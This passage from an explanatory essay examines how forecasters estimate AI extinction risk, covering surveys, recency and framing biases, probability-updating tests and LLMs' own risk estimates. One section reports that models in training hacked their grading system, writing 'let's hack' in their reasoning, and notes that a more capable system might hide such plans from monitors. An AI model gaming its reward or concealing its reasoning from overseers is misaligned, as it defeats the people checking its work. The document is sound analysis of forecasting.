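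Harms has a different complaint. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he praises the scenario but calls it "unrealistically smooth". The authors worked forward by choosing a plausible next step each time, and he compares this to the planning fallacy. Wars, terrorist attacks and sudden new laws are individually unlikely, so a writer who always picks the likeliest next event leaves them all out. Lifland gave Filan an example of the problem. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the likeliest single month is always an ordinary one. Over two years, though, the chance of at least one extraordinary event is

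1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%

A scenario without surprises can therefore be more probable than any other detailed scenario and still be misleading about the future as a whole. Adding a particular war or scandal would make it more typical of history but less likely to come true. Harms thinks surprises that slow AI down would have larger effects than those that speed it up, so he expects events to happen later than in the scenario, though this wouldn't mean its ending is too pessimistic.

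Readers could also mistake the most memorable ending for the authors' forecast. The authors considered the race ending more likely than the slowdown, but Lifland told Filan that he gives less than a 50% chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone, since keeping people alive would take very little of its resources. They included the slowdown ending partly because they feared a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. Harms thinks the slowdown ending depends on wildly optimistic miracles. A hopeful story can be as vivid as a frightening one, so readers have the same reason to be careful with it.

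Nobody has measured whether reading *AI 2027* changes people's probability estimates, or by how much. Lifland believes that many readers came to take short timelines more seriously, but the forecasts in its appendices could explain that as easily as the story could.

### Surveys and experiments on AI risk stories

The nearest thing to a measurement comes from a survey that attendees answered before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

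About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys before and after the event that the researchers could match. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares report these medians as 50% and 70%, the midpoints of the ranges.

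This makes the change look larger than it was. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer at all. Of the rest, 29 went up and 6 went down. The shift depended heavily on how much people already knew about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
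| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Vividness could explain this pattern, because newcomers had fewer images of AI catastrophe in mind before the talk. But ordinary learning could also explain it, because the arguments were new to them too. Little can be concluded about the self-described experts, since there were only ten and only two changed their answers. Average confidence also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs, but a gripping talk could have the same effect whether or not its arguments were sound.

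Of 89 people who heard an author argue that AI will kill everyone, 29 raised their answers afterwards and 6 lowered them. The statistical tests show that this audience shifted, but it would take many talks, by speakers on both sides, to show that such talks shift people too far. The audience knew what he would argue and should already have allowed for it in their first answers, so the imbalance may mean that they had not. But they all heard the same talk, and if it was better than they had reason to expect, nearly all of them could reasonably move in the same direction.

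The survey had no control group that heard a different talk or a drier version of the same arguments. The speaker was one of the survey's two authors, and people answering just after his talk may have felt pressure to agree with him. The audience had also chosen to come to an event with an alarming title, and 93% of them already thought that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

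The 70% figure is also conditional, because people were asked to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". For example, someone who puts the risk at 70% in that case and at 10% if governments intervene strongly, and who thinks the two cases equally likely, would have an overall estimate of 40%. Quoting the 70% as the audience's p(doom) would leave out the possibility that people act on the warning.

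Experiments with a comparison group give better evidence about how stories affect people's concerns. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

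This weakens the argument that doomsday stories crowd out people's other concerns. It also shows that even brief exposure can change what people worry about. But Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether the headlines made estimates less accurate. A headline also carries information, such as the fact that some experts are worried, so a reader who becomes more concerned may not be responding to vividness.

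Some campaigners believe that extinction is too remote to move people much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for communications and policy organizations, argue that people avoid thinking about death, struggle to imagine exponential growth and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. They contrast this with public concern about jobs, relationships and mental health, which they tested in their own messages. Their argument fits Sherman and colleagues' finding that a disease seemed less likely when it was hard to picture. But people who already think the danger is real may not act on a message about it, so weak engagement is not evidence of a low probability estimate.

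None of these studies isolates the effect of vividness on AI researchers. To do that, an experimenter would have to randomly assign researchers to read the same claims and evidence as either a story or a plain summary, then compare the probabilities the two groups give. The experiment would also need a reassuring story and its plain summary, to test whether vividness lowers risk estimates in a reassuring story as much as it raises them in an alarming one.

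### How much should one incident change?

Real incidents can be as vivid as invented ones, but they are also evidence. *AI 2027* mentions one that came to light while it was being written. OpenAI researchers found that models in training had hacked the system that graded them to get higher scores. The researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls this kind of behavior specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective in a way its designers did not want.

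In Carlsmith's chain, this bears mainly on the third stage, alignment difficulty, which he put at 40%. To update it, a forecaster needs two further probabilities: the chance of hearing such a report if alignment is as difficult as that stage requires, and the chance of hearing it if it is not. Suppose that these are 90% and 60%. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The second is high because models trained to maximize a score might well exploit a faulty grader even if nothing worse is wrong with them. Then

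odds after the report = (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.9 / 0.6) = 1

which is a probability of 50%. If the other stages stay the same, Carlsmith's product rises from 5.1% to 6.4%.

A forecaster struck by the phrase "let's hack" might focus on how well the incident fits a story of AI escaping human control, and barely consider how likely the incident would be if that story were false. If the forecaster put that second probability at 10% instead of 60%, the estimate for the third stage would rise to 86% and the estimate for the whole chain to 11%. A forecaster determined to dismiss the incident might insist that it was equally likely either way, and leave the estimates unchanged. Both should be asked to defend their probability of seeing the incident if the story were false, because that is where they disagree.

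The number of models being trained matters too. Suppose such hacking occurs in 1% of training runs if alignment is difficult and in 0.5% if it is not. After 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one case is more than 99% on either assumption, so a forecaster learns almost nothing from the fact that a case exists. The forecaster would learn more from the frequency, since the first assumption predicts about ten cases and the second about five. But a news story usually describes the case without mentioning the hundreds of runs without one.

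The incident has little or no bearing on several other stages, including those about how strongly companies want to deploy AI agents and whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. It might change the estimate for the fourth stage, at which deployed systems do more than $1 trillion of damage, but the direction is unclear. The researchers caught the models, which suggests that monitoring can work. However, they succeeded partly because the models described their plan in plain English, which a more capable system might not do.

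## Do forecasters overreact to the latest news?

Someone who follows AI closely reads about incidents like the "let's hack" case every week, along with new models, safety results and policy changes, and has to combine them into one estimate. The recency effect is the tendency to give the latest evidence more weight than it deserves. Psychologists test for it by giving two groups the same evidence in opposite orders. If the order carries no information, both groups should finish with the same estimate, so a sizable gap means at least one group has made a mistake.

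### Why the last item wins

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) explained such gaps with a model based on anchoring. In this model, as Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe it in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, people who give an estimate after each new item adjust their current estimate, and the higher it is, the more the same piece of contrary evidence lowers it.

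In a simple version of the model, evidence of strength s (between 0 and 1) raises an estimate P to P + s(1 − P) if it is alarming and lowers it to P − sP if it is reassuring. Suppose a forecaster at 50% reads one alarming report and one reassuring report, each of strength 0.4. If the alarming report comes first, the estimate rises to 70% and then falls to 42%. If the reassuring one comes first, the estimate falls to 30% and then rises to 58%. The order of the reports alone changes the final estimate by 16 points.

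This model predicts that the order of two reports makes no difference if both are alarming, and *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies that prediction to auditors. The model predicts a recency effect when the evidence conflicts, and the experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found one. The effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, and it persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task. AI news conflicts in the same way, with a worrying test result one week and a better monitoring method the next.

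A related explanation is that people give too little weight to what they already believed. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, participants watched eight beads come out of a hidden box and estimated which of two boxes it was. Estimates for a box were higher when the beads favoring it came mostly at the end than when the same beads came in reverse order. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) shows that someone who underweights prior beliefs can overreact to news and yet hold views that are too moderate on average. Such a person's beliefs may keep following the most recent signals and never settle.

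In their model, this form of recency pushes low estimates of AI risk up and high ones down, even when mild news points the other way. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's starting odds by the strength of the new evidence. Suppose a forecaster at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, first shrinks those odds toward even by raising them to the power 0.8. Mildly reassuring news, 1.5 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is not, should lower the estimate to 3.4%, but the forecaster ends up at about 6%. The same mistake would take someone at 95% down to 94% after mildly alarming news.

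AI systems change over time, unlike the box the beads came from. A test of this year's models is usually better evidence about the systems that might one day cause a catastrophe than a test from 2020, so forecasters have good reason to give newer results more weight. This is a bias only when they add more weight than the newer results' greater relevance justifies.

### Too much from weak evidence, too little from strong

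Most experiments on how people revise probabilities have found that they react too little to new information rather than too much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, quote a 2019 review of this research that calls reacting too little "by far the dominant direction of bias". But they noticed that in all of the more than 500 experimental conditions the review lists with simple two-way signals, the signal pointed the right way at least 60% of the time. Those conditions don't cover weaker signals, which are common in real news.

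They therefore gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People reacted too little to signals that were right at least two-thirds of the time, and too much to signals that were right less than 60% of the time. They treated the very weakest signals as if they were twice as strong as they were. The pattern roughly fits

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

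where strength is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the signal is under one possibility than the other. The switch from overreaction to underreaction comes at signals that are right 64% of the time, which makes them about 1.8 times as likely under the true possibility.

Using the illustrative figures of 90% and 60%, the "let's hack" report is 1.5 times as likely if alignment is difficult as if it isn't. By this formula, a reader who should go from 40% to 50% would go to 51%, an error hardly worth correcting. The error is larger with strong evidence, to which people underreact. Someone at 50% who learns something 20 times as likely under one possibility as under the other should go to 95%, but would stop at about 88%. Many small overreactions could still add up if the news mostly pointed one way, although Augenblick and colleagues also found that people who see several signals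 don't take enough account of how many there are.

Betting and financial markets showed the same pattern with real money at stake. The data covered more than 20,000 sporting events and 955 expiry dates for options on the S&P 500, an American stock index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and the day's news meant little, and too little when the outcome was near. An AI catastrophe, if it happens, may be decades away, so this suggests that forecasters will overreact to ordinary headlines and underreact to the rare result that matters. However, these contracts last months, so applying the pattern to a question that spans decades is a considerable leap.

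### How far may an estimate move?

A forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of their possible later estimates, and this rule limits how much change they can expect. Someone whose estimate is 10% but who sees a 60% chance that it will be 20% or more next year expects an average of at least 12%, so the 10% is too low. Nobody should give more than a 50% chance that their estimate will at least double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise at least tenfold.

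The limit still allows a forecaster to expect their estimate of the risk to rise. Katja Grace, who has led surveys of AI researchers, gives the example of people in a boat who think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream they will see a sign if the river is safe. They will probably see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, even though they will probably survive. A forecaster who expects powerful AI to arrive, and thinks it will probably turn out fine, is in a similar position, because each year of progress removes a way of avoiding the danger altogether. But seeing no sign should only raise the estimate in the boat from 8% to 10%. Anyone who jumps to 50% has either learned something else or started too low.

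Carlsmith thinks his original 5% estimate was too low. In a 2023 essay, he explained why he had raised it to more than 10%. The argument for AI risk had persuaded him years earlier, but it had never felt real, and he had treated that as a reason for doubt. Then he used the new chatbots and was surprised, even though he had expected language models to improve quickly. He concluded that his gut feeling had not reflected what he already knew.

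He could have noticed the problem from his own numbers. He had given a 65% chance that the relevant systems would be feasible by 2070, so an overall risk of 5% implied a risk of about 8% if they were. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that. If he trusted the reaction he expected to have, he should have included it in his estimate from the start.

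Carlsmith illustrates the mistake with a future model that has an 80% chance of being alarmingly capable. Suppose a forecaster would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% on seeing such a model, and at 10% otherwise. The estimate today should be

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%

A forecaster who pictures the model only vaguely might say 20% instead of 50%, which gives an overall estimate of 18%. When the model arrives as expected, the estimate jumps to 50%. The error was in the earlier forecast, although the jump looks like an overreaction to a new product.

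His original stage probabilities support this reading of his case. Setting the probabilities for timelines and incentives to 100% would have raised the product only to just under 10%, so he must also have changed his mind about the later stages. He acknowledges that he may have received enough bad news to justify this change, but suspects he was wrong before.

It is unclear whether a forecaster should defer to a more frightened future self. Carlsmith mentions people with a fear of flying, who know that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise once they are on the plane and should not raise it in advance. He trusts his later reactions to AI more because he will have more information by then. If powerful AI feels less frightening up close, he would take that as evidence too. But people get used to things quickly, so feeling calm about a familiar machine is weak evidence that it is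 safe.

The limits are tightest for people with extreme views. Someone who shares Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% should put the chance of ever reaching 1% at no more than one in 50,000. A skeptic who sees a 10% chance that a leading scientific journal will publish the case for AI risk, and who would move to 1% if it did, should already be at 0.1% or more. At the other end, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should put the chance of ever falling to 99% at no more than 1%. Carlsmith adds that nobody should keep a bad estimate for the sake of consistency. If a skeptic later sees good evidence for 20%, they should move to 20%, however unlikely that would have seemed before.

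### A test for too much movement

Carlsmith also reports that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the whole argument seems far-fetched. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part they are thinking about. Swings like these don't come from new information, and Augenblick and Rabin's test can in principle detect them.

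On average, a rational forecaster's movement (the sum of squared changes in their probability, p) should equal the fall in their uncertainty, which is measured as p(1 − p). A forecaster at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which falls to zero once the answer is known. Their expected movement over the whole period is therefore 0.09, however the news arrives. If it all arrives at once, there is a 10% chance of a jump to 100% (a movement of 0.81) and a 90% chance of a drop to zero (a movement of 0.01), for an average of 0.09.

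A forecaster who moves from 10% to 30% and back two times accumulates movement of 0.16. That is nearly twice the movement expected over the life of the question, even though the forecaster ends up as uncertain as at the start.

Even so, a perfectly rational forecaster could do this. Someone at 10% can have at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 30%, because otherwise the average of their later estimates would exceed 10%. By similar reasoning, someone at 30% can have at most a seven-in-nine chance of falling back to 10%. The chance of both swings is then at most

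⅓ × 7/9 × ⅓ × 7/9 ≈ 6.7%

Among 100 rational forecasters, six or seven could show this pattern, and critics would tend to notice those few. A third swing would lower the limit to about 1.7%. Augenblick and Rabin also give a cutoff that works for any pattern of changes. A single forecast path that starts at 10% fails their test at the usual 5% level only if its total movement exceeds 1.64, which would take more than 40 changes of this size.

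The test becomes much more powerful with many people and many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 world events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. The tendency seemed to be a personal trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, those whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year usually did the same in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71.

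However, excess movement does not always come from overreaction. If a forecaster climbs steadily from 5% to 30% in five-point steps, their movement is only 0.0125, but their uncertainty rises from 0.0475 to 0.21, when we would normally expect it to fall. The test counts this as excess movement too, so a forecaster who began much too low and slowly corrected the mistake could get the same kind of score as one who overreacted to every headline.

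### Are frequent small changes a bad sign?

The AI researcher Thomas Kwa argues in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that forecasters should expect to change their p(doom) often, though people sometimes mock those who change it every week. He imagines an estimate that starts at 50% and moves up or down one point at a time, at random, until it reaches 0% or 100%. On average this takes 2,500 steps, or nearly five changes a week if the evidence arrives evenly over ten years. The arithmetic is the same as in the test above, since the expected movement is 0.25 and each step contributes 0.01², or 0.0001. Starting from 10%, the average would be 900 steps.

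Others on the forum objected that beliefs about AI need not move this way. One, Lawrence, pointed out that steps of ten points would reduce the 2,500 to 25. He also described a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years, and expects no warning. This person's estimate changes by less than 0.1 points in a typical week, and changes a lot only if the catastrophe occurs. Both forecasters are rational, but they disagree about whether the evidence will arrive gradually or all at once.

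Kwa and Lawrence then wrote a joint statement agreeing that weekly changes of a point or more can be rational under reasonable assumptions, and that a capable forecaster will almost never face a situation where no evidence arrives until the end. They also noted that superforecasters make many small changes, and that rounding these off makes their near-term forecasts worse. Kwa thought there is enough AI news to make frequent small changes reasonable, while Lawrence was unsure that this applies to most people. Neither recommended trying to make a change every week.

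The size of the changes matters more than how often they happen. Another commenter noticed that his estimate often moved by five points within one to three weeks. Each such change adds as much movement as 25 one-point changes. A forecaster who started at 50% and made one five-point change every two weeks would reach the expected total of 0.25 in less than four years. That is too fast for someone who expects to remain unsure for a decade, but it could be reasonable for someone who expects to know the answer within four years.

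### How AI forecasts have changed

Forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI have moved much earlier, according to figures that Sarma and colleagues collected. The first two rows below come from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. In the last row, the older figure comes from a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when enough computing power will be available. The newer figure comes from analyses that put more recent data into models of this kind.

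| Forecast | Earlier central estimate | Later central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 (survey in 2022) | 2047 (survey in 2023) |
| Full automation of labor | 2164 (survey in 2022) | 2116 (survey in 2023) |
| AGI, on Metaculus | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (early 2026) |
| Cotra's computing model | about 2050 (in 2020) | about 2030 (in 2025) |

The 13-year shift between two annual surveys does not by itself show that researchers overreacted to ChatGPT, which appeared between the surveys, because a median date can move a long way when beliefs have barely changed. Suppose a typical researcher in 2022 gave a 40% chance of such machines by 2047 and a 50% chance by 2060. Raising the first figure to 50% moves the median date by 13 years, although the probability has risen by only ten points. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no series of expected values,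 however erratic, can show irrationality unless one also knows how uncertain the person was, and the same problem applies to median dates. The 69-year gap between the two survey questions in 2023 also shows that wording affects these dates.

Later revisions are more revealing, because estimates should tend to drift back if forecasters overreacted and keep moving in the same direction if they reacted too little. Augenblick and colleagues mention a well-known example of underreaction from finance, in which a company's share price often keeps drifting the same way after an earnings announcement. The Metaculus forecast moved 37 years earlier over about six years, which looks more like a slow correction than a series of overreactions. Sarma and colleagues also report that recent progress has exceeded the assumptions behind Cotra's 2020 model, which suggests that its original date of about 2050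 was too late.

Some of this was probably real news. Sarma and colleagues cite a measurement of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Forecasters in 2020 did not have this measurement, and even the XPT's participants in 2022 underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. A rational forecaster can be surprised several times in the same direction. The 2023 survey is harder to explain entirely this way, because research published by 2020 had already shown that language models improved predictably with more computing power and data. The most likely explanation is a mixture of news and late correction, but the survey medians can't show how much each contributed.

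Predicted dates for AGI have recently moved earlier, which also counts against an older charge of bias. A review of historical predictions found that forecasters tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked, although Sarma and colleagues caution that the review used a limited dataset. If forecasters were still doing this, their predicted dates would move about one year later each year. On Metaculus, the predicted wait instead fell from about 50 years to about seven.

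Sarma and colleagues think the agreement between surveys, markets and computing models strengthens the case for earlier dates, but it does so only partly, because the people behind all three follow the same news and read one another's forecasts. Prediction markets also often move quickly toward earlier dates after a major model release, and some of those moves may be overreactions even if forecasts as a whole have moved too slowly over the long run. One way to find out would be to compare the forecast just after each release with the forecast a few months later.

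Individual forecasters have not all moved in the same direction. Kokotajlo moved his median date later before *AI 2027* came out, which could be a sensible response to slower progress or a correction of an earlier overreaction.

Estimates of the risk itself have changed less uniformly than forecast dates for AGI. Carlsmith doubled his estimate, while Thorstad came to think his own 0.00002% had been too high. Both could see the same progress in AI, but Thorstad's doubts had always been about the later stages. Earlier dates for AGI therefore don't reliably show whether people's estimates of catastrophe have risen, or should have.

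### Testing AI risk estimates

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to world events, baseball games and sports betting, and none of those datasets can show whether AI forecasters overreact. The test works over any period, so it can be run without waiting for a catastrophe, but it needs a lot of data. As a rule of thumb, they recommend a total movement (the sum of squared changes in probability) of at least 3, which would take 75 changes between 10% and 30%, or 1,200 changes of five percentage points. Carlsmith's published revision from 5% to just over 10% contributes about 0.0025.

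Collecting estimates from thousands of people would not show whether forecasters overreact if they were all forecasting the same catastrophe. One alarming news story could raise everyone's estimates at once, making the group look irrational even if each person had responded correctly. A better study would regularly ask the same people for probabilities on many separate AI questions, such as whether a model will pass a certain test or cause a certain kind of accident by a fixed date. Participants should also avoid rounding too much, because in one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding to the nearest 10% made a perfectly rational forecaster appear to move 9% too much.

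## How far do question wording and number format move the answers?

The way a researcher asks for a probability can change the number people give, and rounding is a small example of this. A framing effect is a difference in people's answers when the same question is asked in different words or formats. Anchoring is one possible cause, because an answer scale or a list of examples shows people numbers before they have thought of their own. Few people have a settled probability for an AI catastrophe, so answers about it may be especially easy to change.

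### Percentages and "1 in X"

In a public survey accompanying the XPT, the tournament's organizers asked 912 college graduates to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Their median answers, both for extinction from any cause and for extinction caused by AI, fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts.

Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, describes the follow-up in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The researchers went back to the same people, showed them some events with known probabilities, and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million).

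| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Some later accounts compare the 5% with the 1 in 30 million, which mixes up the two questions.

The examples contained no information about AI, yet the median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. At least one of the two medians must therefore miss the true probability by a factor of more than 700, but the survey doesn't show which. Percentages may push answers up, because people often go no lower than 1%, while the examples may push them down. When the researchers later removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may only be trying to say that the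 risk is very low. People may also have taken being asked the same question again, this time with a list of rare events, as a hint that their first answers were too high.

The median for AI as a share of the median for all causes hardly changed, at 40% in the first format and 50% in the second. These ratios of medians may not describe any one person's view, but they suggest that the new format mostly changed how people turned "unlikely" into a number. It seems to have had much less effect on how dangerous they thought AI was compared with everything else.

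Karger gives another example of how loosely people use these numbers. On a *New York Times* podcast, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. By his account, she said she had to be an optimist, and then put it at about 15%. Many people would find 15% terrifying, so two people can give the same number and mean different things by it.

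The follow-up survey changed the format and added the examples of rare events at the same time, so it can't show which change moved the answers. Readers disagreed about this when discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One expected the examples to matter more than the switch from percentages to odds. Another thought the switch alone would be enough to move the answers, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. A third suggested separating the effects by comparing two groups. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as a 0.0003% chance of dying from lightning. The other would answer in the form "1 in X" after seeing common ones, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

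### Would experts be affected too?

The same discussion turned to whether the tournament's own forecasts had this problem. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the effect was probably weaker there, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the issue agreed but said a weaker effect could still be enormous. If odds and examples lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI would fall from 0.38% to roughly 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to roughly 1 in 330,000. Both groups would then rate the danger about as likely as death by lightning, and the gap between them would almost disappear.

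Nobody had tried this on either group when Karger gave his interview in September 2024. Some indirect evidence suggests that superforecasters are less sensitive to the format. Their median for human extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so their 0.38% for 2100 was not just the lowest percentage they were willing to give. They might still have given a different answer if asked for odds.

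Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, considered the same problem for their survey of 2,778 AI researchers. They thought expertise and mathematical training might reduce the effect. They also noticed that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, and took this as a sign that more examples of risks would not drastically lower their estimates. This evidence is weak because people who already find AI alarming are more likely to spend time thinking about it, and because thinking about AI is different from comparing its risk with that of lightning strikes.

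The institute has since made low probabilities a separate research topic. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways of asking for them as one of five priorities. Karger told Rodriguez about a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others. The experiment had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people by then, and Karger wasn't sure the result would hold.

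He also tried the method on Rodriguez, who first guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, which was closer to the answer he gave of about 1 in 50,000. But there are records of deaths from stings, and the method may not work for an event that has never happened.

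### Tasks, occupations and dates

Wording can change researchers' answers even when the number format stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply ("full automation of labor"). Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation of labor should come no later than the automation of every task. But the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so an unusual group of respondents in one year can't explain it.

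Some of the gap may come from how the researchers set up the questions. They told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but only for the question about tasks. Before asking about all occupations, they had people consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case could easily make the automation of all occupations seem further away.

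Respondents may also have misread the question. Grace and colleagues told them to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, but Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment. If policy researchers writing about the survey read the milestone that way, some respondents probably did too.

The method of calculation adds some uncertainty to the later date. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to three points from each person and averaged the curves. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their curves had to be extrapolated from around 2073 to reach 2116.

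The other half received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years until they expected each to be reached. For machines that can do every task, this group reached 50% at 17 years, while the group given fixed years reached it at 34. Grace and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, yet the two groups would disagree about whether such machines are more likely than not within 20 years. The same pattern appeared in earlier surveys. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the published estimate of 2047 gives them equal weight.

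Not every wording change affects the answers. The researchers also asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and they showed some respondents an extra example of such research, about reducing bias in AI models. The extra example made no detectable difference to their answers.

### Four ways to ask about extinction

Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

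| Version of the question | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should be no higher than the first, but its median is twice as high. This breaks the conjunction rule, though only between groups of respondents, as in the Istanbul forecasts about Poland. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the means differ by about 2.7 standard errors and the 2022 survey produced the same two medians.

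The medians make the effect look larger than it is. Most people answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them change their answers. The share giving at least 10% ranged from 41% to 51% across the three versions, and the means for the first two differ by only about three points.

Naming a cause may have helped respondents picture how extinction could happen, as the invasion of Poland did for the break in relations. Some may also have read the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans could not control AI. That probability could reasonably be higher, and the answers would then be coherent. Grace and colleagues did not ask respondents how they understood the question.

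The 100-year limit had little effect. The mean was about two points lower than for the version without a deadline, which is the expected direction but could be due to chance. Either researchers think nearly all of the danger will come within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

A fourth question produced a larger inconsistency, this time mostly among the same people. Nearly all respondents also imagined that machines able to do every task already existed, and divided 100% among possible outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave the extremely bad outcomes, "e.g. human extinction", an average of 9%, while the three extinction questions produced averages of 14% to 19%. The 9% should have been the higher figure, because the category includes more than extinction and respondents were assuming that very powerful AI had arrived.

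Support theory could explain the difference in averages. Someone dividing 100% among several outcomes has to consider the good ones, while someone asked only about extinction may think only about extinction. The medians are much closer, at 5% for the fourth question and 5% or 10% for the others, so the difference comes mainly from people who gave high numbers. The wording also affects whether researchers seem to have become less worried. The average on the fourth question fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the average on the general extinction question stayed at about 16%.

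### What 241 language models answered

In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first version of the extinction question. Their median answer was 10%, twice the researchers' median. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%.

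Agreement among 241 forecasters would be impressive if each had examined the question separately. These models learned from much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys, and developers train them in similar ways to answer sensitive questions. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to experts, surveys, forecasters or the like. A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large group. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, then n forecasters are worth about as much as

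n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, 241 models are worth about two. If they are all repeating an average of what people have written, they add nothing to the original estimates.

Kauk also considers whether the models' estimates might draw on information about their own abilities. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. But price is only a rough guide to ability, and a more capable model may just be better at recalling what experts have said. Newer models' estimates were closer together but no higher. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' best guesses but raised the top of their plausible ranges.

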